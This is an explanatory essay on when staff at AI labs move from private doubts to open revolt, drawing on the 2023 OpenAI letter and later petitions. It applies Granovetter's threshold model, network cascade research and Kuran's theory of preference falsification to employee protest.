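# When private doubts among AI lab staff turn into open revolt: thresholds, preference falsification and cascades

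## What a staff revolt at an AI lab is and why it might matter

In November 2023 almost every employee of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed a letter within about a day threatening to quit unless the board of directors resigned. About 500 people had signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and 747 of 770 had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Most staff petitions at AI companies attract only a small share of the workforce. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to reject a deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), but Google's parent company employs well over 100,000 people.

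Both letters were staff revolts. A staff revolt is open collective opposition by employees to those who run their company, by letter, walkout, refusal to work or threat to resign. The target can be the board, the chief executive or both. OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman, against the board that had dismissed him. A joint statement that the bosses also sign is not a staff revolt. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government for help in developing tools to slow the automation of AI research. It has more signatures than either letter, but it doesn't oppose the signatories' employers, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it.

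### Who holds power in an AI lab

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all labs, though Google DeepMind is part of a much larger firm. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) points out that many of these companies began as idealistic research labs with a scientific culture of openness, which partly explains the name.

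The board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company day to day and decides, directly or through managers, what people work on. Investors supply money and sometimes computing hardware. Staff usually have no formal say over any of this, but they know how to build the models. During the OpenAI crisis, all of them used what power they had within a few days. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday and named a replacement on the Sunday. Staff threatened to leave. The Irish Times reported that venture investors explored legal action and that Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, committed to hiring Altman and any employee who chose to follow him.

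That threat had force because such people are hard to replace. According to Brookings' *Researchers united*, the work requires running clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, knowing in detail how the hardware behaves, and understanding the mathematics deeply. A doctorate takes years, so a lab that loses its best researchers cannot quickly find others as good. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi's outlet, Axios, that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep top research talent.

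There are signs that staff have used this leverage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to document the politics inside the company. It is hard to say how much the staff alone achieved, since Curi's sources also describe executives adapting to a public backlash against AI that was growing anyway.

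Staff leverage is uneven and may be temporary. A lab may dread losing a few dozen particular researchers but care little about losing a few dozen other employees. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a polemical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "we could leave" is a threat only if leaving creates a problem the lab cannot solve some other way, and that AI systems that do a growing part of a researcher's job are another way to solve it. This logic holds even if the essay's timetable is wrong.

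### Forms of protest and what they cost

Ways of objecting differ in how much an employee risks or gives up. An anonymous signature carries the least risk because management sees only a total, though the organisers may check that each signer works at the company. A named signature is riskier because managers and future employers can read it for years. A walkout, in which people leave their desks for an hour or a day, also shows managers who is missing, and it takes working time. Refusing to work on a project is riskier still, since it gives the company a straightforward reason for dismissal. An employee who resigns gives up the most, losing a salary, usually some unvested shares, and the chance to object again from inside the company.

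This order is rough. People who choose a moderate form of protest can lose their jobs anyway. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* recounts that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Outside job offers can also make quitting much less risky. By the time most of OpenAI's staff signed their letter, Microsoft had promised them jobs, and Salesforce's chief executive was publicly offering to match their salaries. Signing the letter also meant only threatening to resign under one's own name, which is a far smaller step than resigning.

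One form of revolt can prompt another. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who kept their jobs then endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. Endorsing his concerns took less sacrifice than resigning.

More staff join a protest when it takes little effort and risk, but management then learns less about what they would do next. A chief executive who receives 600 signatures does not learn how many of the signers would quit.

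### Employees as a check on their leaders

One argument for relying on employees is that they can see risks before outsiders do. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a company releases a model to the public. Outsiders have little to inspect at that stage. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote, "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else." The Google employees who signed the April 2026 letter said their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They added that AI systems "can centralize power".

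If a lab's leaders misuse a model that nobody outside has seen, most of the possible witnesses work at the lab. This point about access holds even though employees have an obvious interest in seeing themselves as vigilant.

Staff can act as a check on their leaders only if they notice what the leaders are doing, object to it, and act together.

Staff find it hardest to notice what leaders are doing when the leaders take care to hide it. The extreme case is a covert power grab, in which a company's leaders try to gain illegitimate control of the company or a state while hiding the attempt from most staff. An engineer can work on one component for years without learning what the whole system is for.

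Staff don't automatically object. Brookings argues that technical staff often care about different things than leadership does, partly because they hear more from critics and have less ego at stake in changing their minds. But they also chose to work for these leaders, and many own shares in the company. Almost all of OpenAI's staff joined a revolt in support of its chief executive, which is a reason to doubt that staff naturally oppose a powerful boss.

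Acting together also matters, because a company can carry on after losing three employees but not after losing 747 out of 770. An employee alone can report a concern internally, but *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, drew on interviews in which many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. An employee alone is also easy to fire. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three researchers from OpenAI say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the firings may have discouraged those who stayed from speaking up. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that were normal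 a week earlier.

A staff protest can fail even when many people join it. Obsolete argues that open letters have stopped working. It cites a 2026 letter against certain military uses of the companies' models, which nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed. The companies' Pentagon deals went ahead anyway. This is good evidence about letters signed by a small minority of staff, but much weaker evidence about letters signed by nearly everyone. It is therefore important to understand what makes a small protest grow into one that nearly everyone joins.

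The subject here is that growth: why people who have noticed something, and who object to it, do or do not act together.

### Two theories of who joins

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) started from the fact that joining a protest gets safer as it grows. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large riot, and an employer finds it harder to punish any one striker in a large strike. People differ in how much safety they need. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. Someone with a threshold of zero will sign a letter even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 names. A cascade happens when each new signature brings the total up to someone else's threshold, so that person signs too.

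Granovetter treats a person's threshold as the point at which the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks vary for reasons unrelated to conviction, so a threshold doesn't measure how strongly someone feels. On this account, teachers without tenure should have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, even if both groups are equally angry about their pay. At a lab, a researcher with savings and three job offers might join first over a mild irritation, while a new hire whose right to live in the country depends on the job might be appalled and join last.

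The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes a private preference, which is what a person wants, from a public preference, which is what the person lets others see. The two differ when honesty is risky, and Kuran calls the resulting pretence preference falsification. The leading example is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised nearly everyone, including the people who brought them down. Citizens had hidden their dislike of those governments for so long that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising, and the governments looked invincible. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view and each wrongly thinks few others do. It may not last, because people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it and are worse off for it, as Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview. Some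 of them are therefore ready to stop as soon as stopping looks safe.

The theories are compatible, and writers often conflate them, but they identify different obstacles to revolt. Suppose every employee at a lab knows that most colleagues think the leadership reckless. On Granovetter's account, they may all still stay silent, because being the third person to sign a letter is dangerous however many colleagues silently agree with it. They would learn nothing new from an anonymous survey. If instead each employee believes that almost no one else has doubts, the same survey might be enough to start a revolt.

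### Why the number who object does not settle the number who protest

Two hypothetical labs have ten employees each. At the first, four employees are content and would never sign a letter of protest. The other six object, and their thresholds, the number of colleagues who must sign before they will, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs unprompted. That signature leads the colleague with a threshold of 1 to sign, those two signatures bring in the next person, and so on until all six objectors have signed.

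At the second lab all ten employees object. One has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and the other seven have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first employee signs, but nobody else is willing to be second, so the letter gets only one signature even though everyone objects. If just one of the two people with a threshold of 2 had been willing to sign after a single colleague, all ten would have signed.

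Anyone comparing the two letters from outside would conclude that the first lab was in uproar and the second had one eccentric objector. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A chief executive who takes a short list of signatures as proof that staff are content may be badly wrong, as may an observer who takes 747 signatures as proof that 747 people would have objected on their own.

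## Granovetter's threshold model of how one signature leads to the next

The two ten-person labs are small versions of a crowd that Granovetter invented to introduce the threshold model. A hundred people are milling about in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, and the others join one by one until all 100 are rioting.

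If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends after the first broken window, just as the letter at the second lab ended after one signature. The other 99 people are the same, and the average threshold has risen by 0.01.

Sociologists at the time tended to explain a riot by the norms or beliefs the rioters had come to share. Granovetter thought this left out how individual preferences combine, which can lead a group to do what hardly any of its members want. He cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think their crimes were right or even particularly want to commit them. Each went along because he would have lost status by refusing once others had joined. A long list of signatures could in principle form the same way.

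### The rule and its graph

The model applies when people choose between two options, such as signing or not signing, and the costs or benefits of each option depend on how many others choose it. In each round, everyone looks at how many people have joined so far, and anyone whose threshold has been reached joins too.

Write F(x) for the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) for the share who have joined by round t. Then

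r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

If 60% of a crowd has joined by round two, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by round three. F(60%) is the share of such people. The process stops when a round adds nobody, which happens when the share who have joined, r, equals F(r). Granovetter calls this an equilibrium. In the basic version nobody leaves after joining, so the process always reaches an equilibrium.

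In a graph of the model, the horizontal axis shows the share of people who have joined, and the curve F shows the share willing to join once that many have. A diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where the two shares are equal. Wherever the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to join than have joined, so the protest grows. A protest that starts from nothing therefore grows until it reaches the point where the curve first meets the diagonal.

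An equilibrium is stable where the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. If a few extra people join on a whim, the protest has more participants than the crowd's thresholds support, and it drifts back to its old size if people are free to leave. A crossing from below the diagonal to above it is a tipping point. A protest slightly smaller than this shrinks, while a slightly larger one grows by itself. The crowd that lacks a person with a threshold of 1 is stuck at one rioter, just below a tipping point. If anyone else broke a second window, the two people with a threshold of 2 would join, and the riot would grow to 100.

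The same group can have one stable outcome in which almost no one takes part and another in which almost everyone does. The game theorist Thomas Schelling worked on similar models in the 1970s. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling mainly looked for all the stable outcomes, while Granovetter asked which one a group reaches if it starts with no participants. A staff letter starts with no signatures, so Granovetter's version suits it better.

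### Why the spread of thresholds matters

Real crowds are unlikely to have exactly one person at each threshold, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve, with most thresholds near the average and few far from it. He kept the crowd at 100 people and the average threshold at 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around the average.

When the standard deviation of thresholds is small, almost nobody has a very low threshold, so almost nobody riots. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

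Near that point, about two people in the crowd will riot unprompted. They bring in a third, three bring in a fourth, and the riot stalls at about six, where the number of people willing to riot only just equals the number already rioting. With a slightly wider spread, the number willing stays above the number rioting, and the riot grows until nearly everyone has joined. Widening the spread much further lowers the final number again, towards 50, because more people have thresholds higher than the total number of people in the crowd.

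Granovetter admits that the jump has no obvious sociological explanation and results only from where the curve crosses the diagonal. But because of the jump, someone judging the mood of a workforce only by how reluctant staff were on average could not tell a group that would produce six protesters from one that would produce nearly 100.

Chance differences in who turns up have a similar effect. Suppose a city's people are spread evenly across thresholds from 0% to 99%, with 1% of them at each, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so nobody riots. Another 14% will contain one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so that person riots alone. So just over half of the crowds produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly matched the city. Similarly, two labs that hire from the same pool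 of researchers could respond very differently to the same scandal even if their cultures were the same.

A large riot also becomes more likely as incidents accumulate. If each incident has a one in ten chance of setting one off, a city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has only about a 35% chance. Similarly, each time a lab's leaders give staff a new reason to protest, they create another chance of a large revolt.

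### A lab with 1,000 staff

Consider an imaginary lab with 1,000 employees and a public letter of protest.

| Signatures already on the letter | Staff willing to sign at that point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 120 |
| 120 | 300 |
| 300 | 700 |
| 700 | 950 |

Of the 1,000 staff, 50 would never sign. The ten unconditional signers sign at once. Ten signatures are enough for another 30 people to sign, which brings the total to 40. It then rises to 120, 300, 700 and finally 950. The share of staff who have signed goes from 1% to 95% in six rounds without anyone changing their mind.

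Suppose instead that management dismisses five of the ten unconditional signers before the letter goes out, and that the next 30 people in line have thresholds between 6 and 10. The remaining five sign, but nobody is willing to be sixth, so the letter stalls. By dismissing half a percent of the workforce, management has prevented 940 remaining employees from signing.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a general test for stalls like this. A cascade can reach everyone only if, for every number L below the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. The cascade stops at the first L that doesn't meet this condition. At the lab after the dismissals, it stops at five, because exactly five people have a threshold of five or less.

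If organisers persuaded just five of the 50 people who would never have signed to sign first, the count would again run 10, 40, 120, 300, 700, 950.

The dismissals might also backfire. The example assumes that they don't change anyone else's threshold, but Granovetter is clear that a threshold depends on the situation and can change with it. A large police force makes a riot more dangerous for everyone in it, but it may make some people with strong convictions more eager to join. If the dismissals made one of the next 30 people angry enough to sign sixth, the letter could start gaining signatures again, but if they frightened those 30, the gap would widen.

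### Counts and shares

In the lab of 1,000, a threshold of 50 signatures is the same as a threshold of 5% of staff. Granovetter's crowds all have 100 members, so the distinction doesn't matter in them, but it matters a great deal when comparing companies of different sizes. Macy and Evtushenko point out that the two kinds of threshold rest on different assumptions about the influence of people who have not joined. They make someone with a percentage threshold less willing to join, but have no effect on someone who only counts signatures.

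Whether an employee's threshold is a number of signers or a share of the staff depends on what the employee is waiting for. An engineer who only wants enough names on the letter that journalists won't single anyone out needs a certain number, while one who expects the company to punish the signers unless it can't run without them needs something closer to a share.

The 600 signatures on the Google letter of April 2026 might reassure an engineer whose threshold is a number of signers. They would do little for one whose threshold is a share of the workforce, since less than 1% of employees had signed. When OpenAI employees circulated a letter in November 2023, 600 signatures would have been more than three-quarters of the staff. If many employees have thresholds that depend on the share who have signed, letters at very large companies should rarely set off cascades. The two letters fit that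 prediction, but they also differed in many other ways.

### Friends, teams and networks

Granovetter first refines the model by letting friends count for more than strangers. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people have rioted. If everyone counted equally, this person would not join. But this person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend counts double. The rioters then count for 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

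In Granovetter's simulations, friendship often hindered riots. In the crowd with one person at every threshold, everyone riots only because each new rioter brings in exactly one more. When friendship made some people count for more than others, that chain usually broke, and the most common result was a single rioter. In the crowd without a threshold of 1, friendship sometimes restarted the riot but rarely took it past five or ten people.

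*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) adds the assumption that people see only those they know. Each person acts once a given share of their contacts has acted, so a single person who acts first can move only those contacts for whom one example is enough. With a threshold of 18%, someone with five contacts will follow one of them, because one in five is 20%, but someone with six will not, because one in six is about 17%.

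Watts calls people whom one contact can move "vulnerable", and shows that a large cascade needs enough of them to be in touch with one another. Let z be the average number of contacts, p_k the share of people who have k contacts, and ρ_k the chance that someone with k contacts is vulnerable. Large cascades are possible when

Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z.

Dividing both sides by z makes the left side the average number of new contacts the protest can reach each time it passes along one tie. A contact who isn't vulnerable adds none. The average has to be above one, or the protest dies out close to where it began.

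Signatures can fail to spread for two reasons. If people have few contacts, the network is split into separate groups and a protest can't pass between them. If people have many contacts, one signature is too small a share of what each person sees. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with just few enough contacts for large cascades to be possible, and only one trial produced a large cascade, which spread across the network. That trial started with the same kind of push as the others. A company where every petition has fizzled may be stable, or it may be like these networks, where a similar petition could still set off a large cascade.

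Workplace networks aren't random like the ones in Watts's model. Staff also don't depend entirely on their contacts to learn who has signed. A public letter with a running total shows everyone the same number, which is closer to Granovetter's original model.

Who has signed may still matter more than how many have. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish things that spread after one contact, such as a cold or a football score, from acts that require sacrifice, carry risk or are controversial. People often want to see several of their own contacts do something risky before they join in, and Centola and Macy give four reasons for this. Early participants sacrifice more and achieve less than later ones, a claim is more believable from several independent sources, a movement looks more legitimate when several friends have joined, and excitement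 builds when people gather.

Hearing from one person many times does not have the same effect as seeing several people sign. Ties between distant parts of a network, which are excellent for spreading news, can therefore be useless for spreading a protest. A friend in another office can tell an engineer that a letter exists. But if the engineer needs to see three colleagues sign, the friend can be only one of them, and the friend's other contacts are unlikely to know the engineer.

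Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people with eight neighbours each and then replaced local ties with random ones. When one participating neighbour was enough to make someone join, random ties always sped up the spread. When people needed two, the spread collapsed once about 10% of ties were random, and when they needed three, it collapsed at about 3%. On this account, a letter should move through a lab team by team and have trouble crossing between teams whose members barely know each other.

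Recruiting a few famous researchers may not solve this problem. Centola and Macy gave some people enough influence to move all their neighbours single-handedly, but the protest still needed several ties between groups to keep going afterwards. This is partly because they made everybody else less influential to hold average influence constant.

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, reject the general conclusion about distant ties. Studies of real behaviour find that a fair number of people act after seeing only one contact do so. Eckles and colleagues prove that if even a small fraction of people join before their threshold is met, distant ties speed up the spread again. The early joiners slowly enlarge the protest locally until some distant person knows two people who have joined. This works only if joining is hard to reverse. A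 signature on a public letter is fairly hard to take back, so their result probably fits staff letters better than the earlier one, at least where signing doesn't seem very dangerous.

Networks also complicate what a threshold means. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, divide a population into those who will certainly act, those who might, and those who never will. If A people are certain to act and C people might, the number acting in the next round is A + C·F(R), where R is the number acting now. In the imaginary lab, 10 people are certain to sign, 940 might, and 50 never will.

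Wiedermann and colleagues gave the same rule to everyone who might act, for instance to join once half of their contacts have. The order in which people joined still looked as if thresholds varied widely, because some people were close to those already acting and others were on the edge of the network. Granovetter had suggested estimating people's thresholds from the order in which they join. This result is a reason for caution, since the last person to sign a letter may have been as willing as the first but had little contact with the early signers.

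Their simulations also show that starting a cascade takes more than committed people. When 56% of the population was open to acting and people needed a fifth of their contacts to go first, a cascade started once about 5% were certain to act. When people instead needed half of their contacts to go first, no cascade started, however many were certain to act. With that higher threshold, a cascade started only when everyone in the population was open to acting.

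### A little randomness

In all of Granovetter's examples people follow their thresholds exactly. Someone with a threshold of 6 will wait forever at five signatures. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this with a probability. If T is a person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group now taking part, the chance of that person taking part in the next round is

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where a smaller m means more random behaviour. In their main runs m was 0.2. A person whose threshold has just been met then joins with a probability of 50%, a person ten percentage points short joins with a probability of about 12%, and a person 25 points short joins with a probability below 1%. People could also drop out again.

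Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness in individual decisions made the crowd's behavior more predictable. They drew thresholds for 100 crowds of 100 people from the bell curve at Granovetter's critical point, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. When their decisions were partly random, all 100 crowds reached full participation within about 25 rounds.

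A gap in the thresholds stops a cascade only until someone joins before their threshold is met. At the start of a protest nearly everyone is below their threshold, so nearly any mistake will be to join too early, and in a large group somebody soon does. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about ten rounds, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. Randomness also started some protests in groups that had too few people willing to go first, and it never stopped a protest that would otherwise have succeeded.

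This somewhat weakens the most striking examples. In the lab of 1,000, the letter that stalled at five signatures needs only a sixth to have a chance of growing again. If each of the 30 people next in line has a 5% chance of signing early, the chance that at least one does is nearly 80%. Dismissing five people might therefore only delay a revolt at a company of that size. However, an early signature may take time to appear, and a crisis that lasts a weekend may be too short. The simulation also doesn't include a manager who dismisses anyone who mistakenly signs early.

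Macy and Evtushenko conclude that protest leaders in a small group should make sure the people willing to go first turn up. In a large group, leaders should build general enthusiasm, be patient, and worry less about who has which threshold.

### What the model leaves out

The main objection to the threshold model is that it leaves out the organisers that real protests have. Slee (2012) raises this in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, an essay about explanations of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010. Slee argues that modellers set aside organisations, symbols, shared identity and the slow building of trust because these are harder to simulate than networks and thresholds. Modellers make this choice at the start, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a finding. Historians of social movements have spent decades showing that the omitted factors matter.

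Slee also disputes the idea that larger protests are safer to join. A government can ignore a small protest but not a very large one, and Tiananmen Square did not get safer as the crowd grew. People may join big protests because they matter more, or because the country has split in two and everyone has to pick a side.

Granovetter had answered some of this in advance. In his model, norms, convictions and loyalties help to set each person's threshold. Someone who will open an umbrella once a tenth of the people in the street have done so may still care more about the rain than about the crowd, and someone in a suit that must not get wet will have a lower threshold. Granovetter acknowledges that the model fails where most people's behaviour doesn't depend on what others do.

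The model applies when joining becomes worthwhile for a person at some level of participation and stays worthwhile above it. The reason doesn't have to be safety in numbers, since people who join a large protest because it matters more also have thresholds. Granovetter concedes that the simple model can't handle people who would join at 50% participation and leave at 90% for fear of a crackdown, and that a crowd containing many of them might never settle.

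These replies deal reasonably well with identity and danger, but much less well with strategy. The model starts from a fixed set of thresholds, whereas organisers and managers work to change those thresholds or to change who is present. Granovetter expected the model to be most useful where there are few precedents and little existing structure. A lab in its first real crisis might fit that description. Slee's objection is stronger at a company whose employees have run petitions for years and have mailing lists and experienced organisers, because the model fits such a company much less well.

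Even so, the model helps to explain what organisers do. The OpenAI letter of November 2023 had about 500 signatures at the outset, so most of its readers never had to decide whether to be the second or sixth signer. Whoever collected those signatures had already got the letter past any gap in thresholds below 500, where signing could have stopped, before it reached anyone else.

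## Why staff hide their doubts and what they risk by speaking

Granovetter's model takes everyone's thresholds as given, so it doesn't explain why one engineer would sign a letter alone while another waits for 500 names. Kuran's theory of preference falsification helps explain the difference by deriving each person's threshold from what they gain by being honest and lose by standing out.

### Honesty, reputation and the outcome itself

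Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, describes a country where a government and an opposition compete for support and every citizen has to side openly with one or the other. Each camp rewards its supporters with company, help and a sense of importance, and a bigger camp can offer more. Citizens also care about their integrity, so pretending gets more unpleasant the further it is from what they really think.

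Let x stand for what someone privately wants, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete change, and y for what that person supports in public. The person chooses y to get the most from

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|),

where R is the reward from others and N is the value of integrity, which is highest when y equals x. A citizen who wants complete change but cheers for the government gets the government's rewards and pays for them in integrity.

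Kuran deliberately excludes from the sum anything the person would gain from a new government, because one citizen's support has almost no effect on who governs. A sensible citizen therefore takes the outcome as given and considers only the personal consequences of choosing a side.

Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, brings back the group's decision as something people care about when they speak. According to Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, the book distinguishes intrinsic utility, which comes from what the group decides, from reputational utility, which comes from how others react, and expressive utility, which comes from speaking one's mind. Rasmusen imagines someone who would like a policy of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, in a society that rewards people for supporting 70. This person will say 30 if they care little about reputation,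 and 70 if they feel powerless and don't mind pretending. Most people will weigh all three considerations and answer somewhere in between.

The outcome probably matters more to people in a company than to people in a country. Rasmusen points out that members of small groups know their words may be decisive, and may exaggerate or tone down their views to get their way. A researcher on a safety team of ten might stop a launch by objecting to it, but adding their name to a letter with 600 others probably won't change anything, so Kuran's simpler version fits the letter better.

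Rasmusen also doubts that everyone wants to speak honestly, since many people "do not care to express themselves in the slightest". If that is true, some staff who object strongly will gain almost nothing by saying so.

### How costs turn into a threshold

Suppose an employee who objects to something the company is doing gains v by saying so. Someone who spoke alone would face a penalty of C, in the same units. Management can't punish everyone, so suppose the penalty shrinks to C(1 − s) when a share s of the staff has joined. The employee signs once

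v ≥ C(1 − s), or equivalently s ≥ 1 − v/C.

The employee's threshold is therefore 1 − v/C. With v = 40 and C = 100, it is 60%. If C, the penalty for speaking alone, falls by half to 50, the threshold drops to 20%, even though the employee is no angrier. Anyone whose v is at least C will sign even if no one else does.

This model is much simpler than Kuran's. It assumes that the penalty falls in a straight line as more people sign, whereas a real company might punish the first 50 signers as harshly as the first five, then punish no one once there are 300. But it still shows how sensitive a workforce can be to small changes in the penalty.

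A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, all of whom object. The value they place on speaking honestly rises in equal steps from almost 0 for the mildest objector to 90 for the strongest. If the initial penalty for signing, C, is 91, nobody signs, because even the strongest objector would lose slightly more than honesty is worth to them. If C is 89, the strongest objector signs, which lowers the penalty just enough for the next strongest to sign, and so on until all 1,000 have signed. Reducing the initial penalty by about 2% therefore moves the company from no open opposition to opposition from the whole staff.

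### Why discontent can grow without showing

On Kuran's account, a revolution can come closer when people expect a larger opposition, when the balance of rewards and punishments shifts, or when more people privately want change. The last of these makes a revolution possible but can't start one. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population comes to want complete change, but nobody protests because protesting alone would make each of them worse off. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." He also cites Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960.

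Two silent populations can therefore differ greatly in their potential for revolution. Kuran measures this potential by subtracting the size of the push needed to start a revolution from the size of the change it would bring. Two of his examples start with no open opposition. In one, the opposition would grow to 80% of the population if people came to expect more than 50% to join, so the revolutionary potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the other, it would grow to 100% if people came to expect more than 20% to join, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

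Kuran also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant in the capital matters more to a government than a peasant in a remote region does, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. If an AI lab's hardest-to-replace researchers all have high thresholds, a long list of other signatories may not worry management much.

### Surprising beforehand, obvious afterwards

In September 1977 the CIA judged that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure. He fled 16 months later. As Kuran recounts, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience that older men like himself wouldn't live to see the great explosion in Russia. These people were well informed and had strong reasons to get it right, but they couldn't see how many people would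 join a revolt once it looked safe.

A concession may finally set off a revolt. Kuran notes that shortly before the Iranian Revolution, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. When many people already hate a government, more freedom to criticise it lets them find out how many others do too. Tocqueville had noticed the same thing about France in 1789, and thought that "the most perilous moment for a bad government" comes when it tries to reform. By the same logic, a lab that suddenly relaxes its rules on speaking out could see more open dissent than one that never does, even though its staff have less to complain about.

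Once a revolt has succeeded, it looks inevitable. People who kept quiet for years describe their old grievances freely, and some who were content claim they had always been opposed. This gives historians plenty of grievances to choose from, and Kuran argues that ordinary habits of thought also mislead them. They notice evidence that fits the outcome more readily than evidence that doesn't, and they expect a huge event to have a huge cause. He admires Tocqueville for relying almost entirely on documents written before the French Revolution. Similarly, messages that staff sent before a revolt are better evidence of what they thought than interviews they gave afterwards.

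Deep grievances also exist in many places where no revolt happens. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, a conversation with Mounk, Kuran gives the example of the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Dozens of people had done the same before him without starting an uprising, but his case was on video, and enough Tunisians identified with him to take to the streets.

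This makes the theory hard to test. An uprising looks like proof of hidden discontent, but so might continued calm, since hidden discontent wouldn't be visible. Kuran has said that anyone could refute his prediction of further surprises by accurately forecasting revolutions, including their timing. That would fairly test whether revolutions are unpredictable, but they could be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to people hiding their views. Better evidence has to come from measuring private opinion before any uprising.

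### When people who disagree sign too

Once most of a company has signed a letter, it may be the people who haven't signed who stand out. Suppose that the only person not to sign would face a penalty of P from colleagues, and that this penalty is P × s when a share s has signed. An employee who disagrees with the letter loses w by signing it, and still faces whatever management does to signers. This employee signs once

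P × s ≥ w + C(1 − s), or equivalently s ≥ (w + C)/(P + C).

With w = 40 and both penalties at 100, the threshold is 70%. The same pressure also makes sincere objectors sign sooner. Someone with v = 40 now signs once 30% of staff have signed, instead of waiting for 60%. The only people who never sign are those for whom signing would be worse than the full disapproval of their colleagues.

If people dislike pretending, a regime's strongest supporters should be the last to switch sides. Something like this happened in Iran. As the Shah's defeat became more likely, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini, but not all at once, and some stayed loyal at great personal risk even after the Shah fell. Kuran takes this as evidence against Gordon Tullock's rival theory, in which everyone changes sides as soon as it benefits them.

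Some OpenAI employees later described pressure to sign the November 2023 letter, so some of its signatures may have been insincere. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments turn on people who helped them to power partly because the new leaders understand this problem. They have just seen how quickly public support can vanish, and they can't tell sincere supporters from people who went along with the crowd. A chief executive who returns to office because of a staff letter can't tell which signers were sincere either.

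Whether this kind of pressure takes hold depends partly on how many other people each person can see. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, simulated people deciding whether to obey and enforce a norm that a few fanatics support and nearly everyone else opposes. The norm never spread when everyone could see everyone else, but it could spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours, because a few fanatics can look like a majority in a small group. This suggests that a company-wide list of names should attract fewer unwilling signers than a series of requests within small teams.

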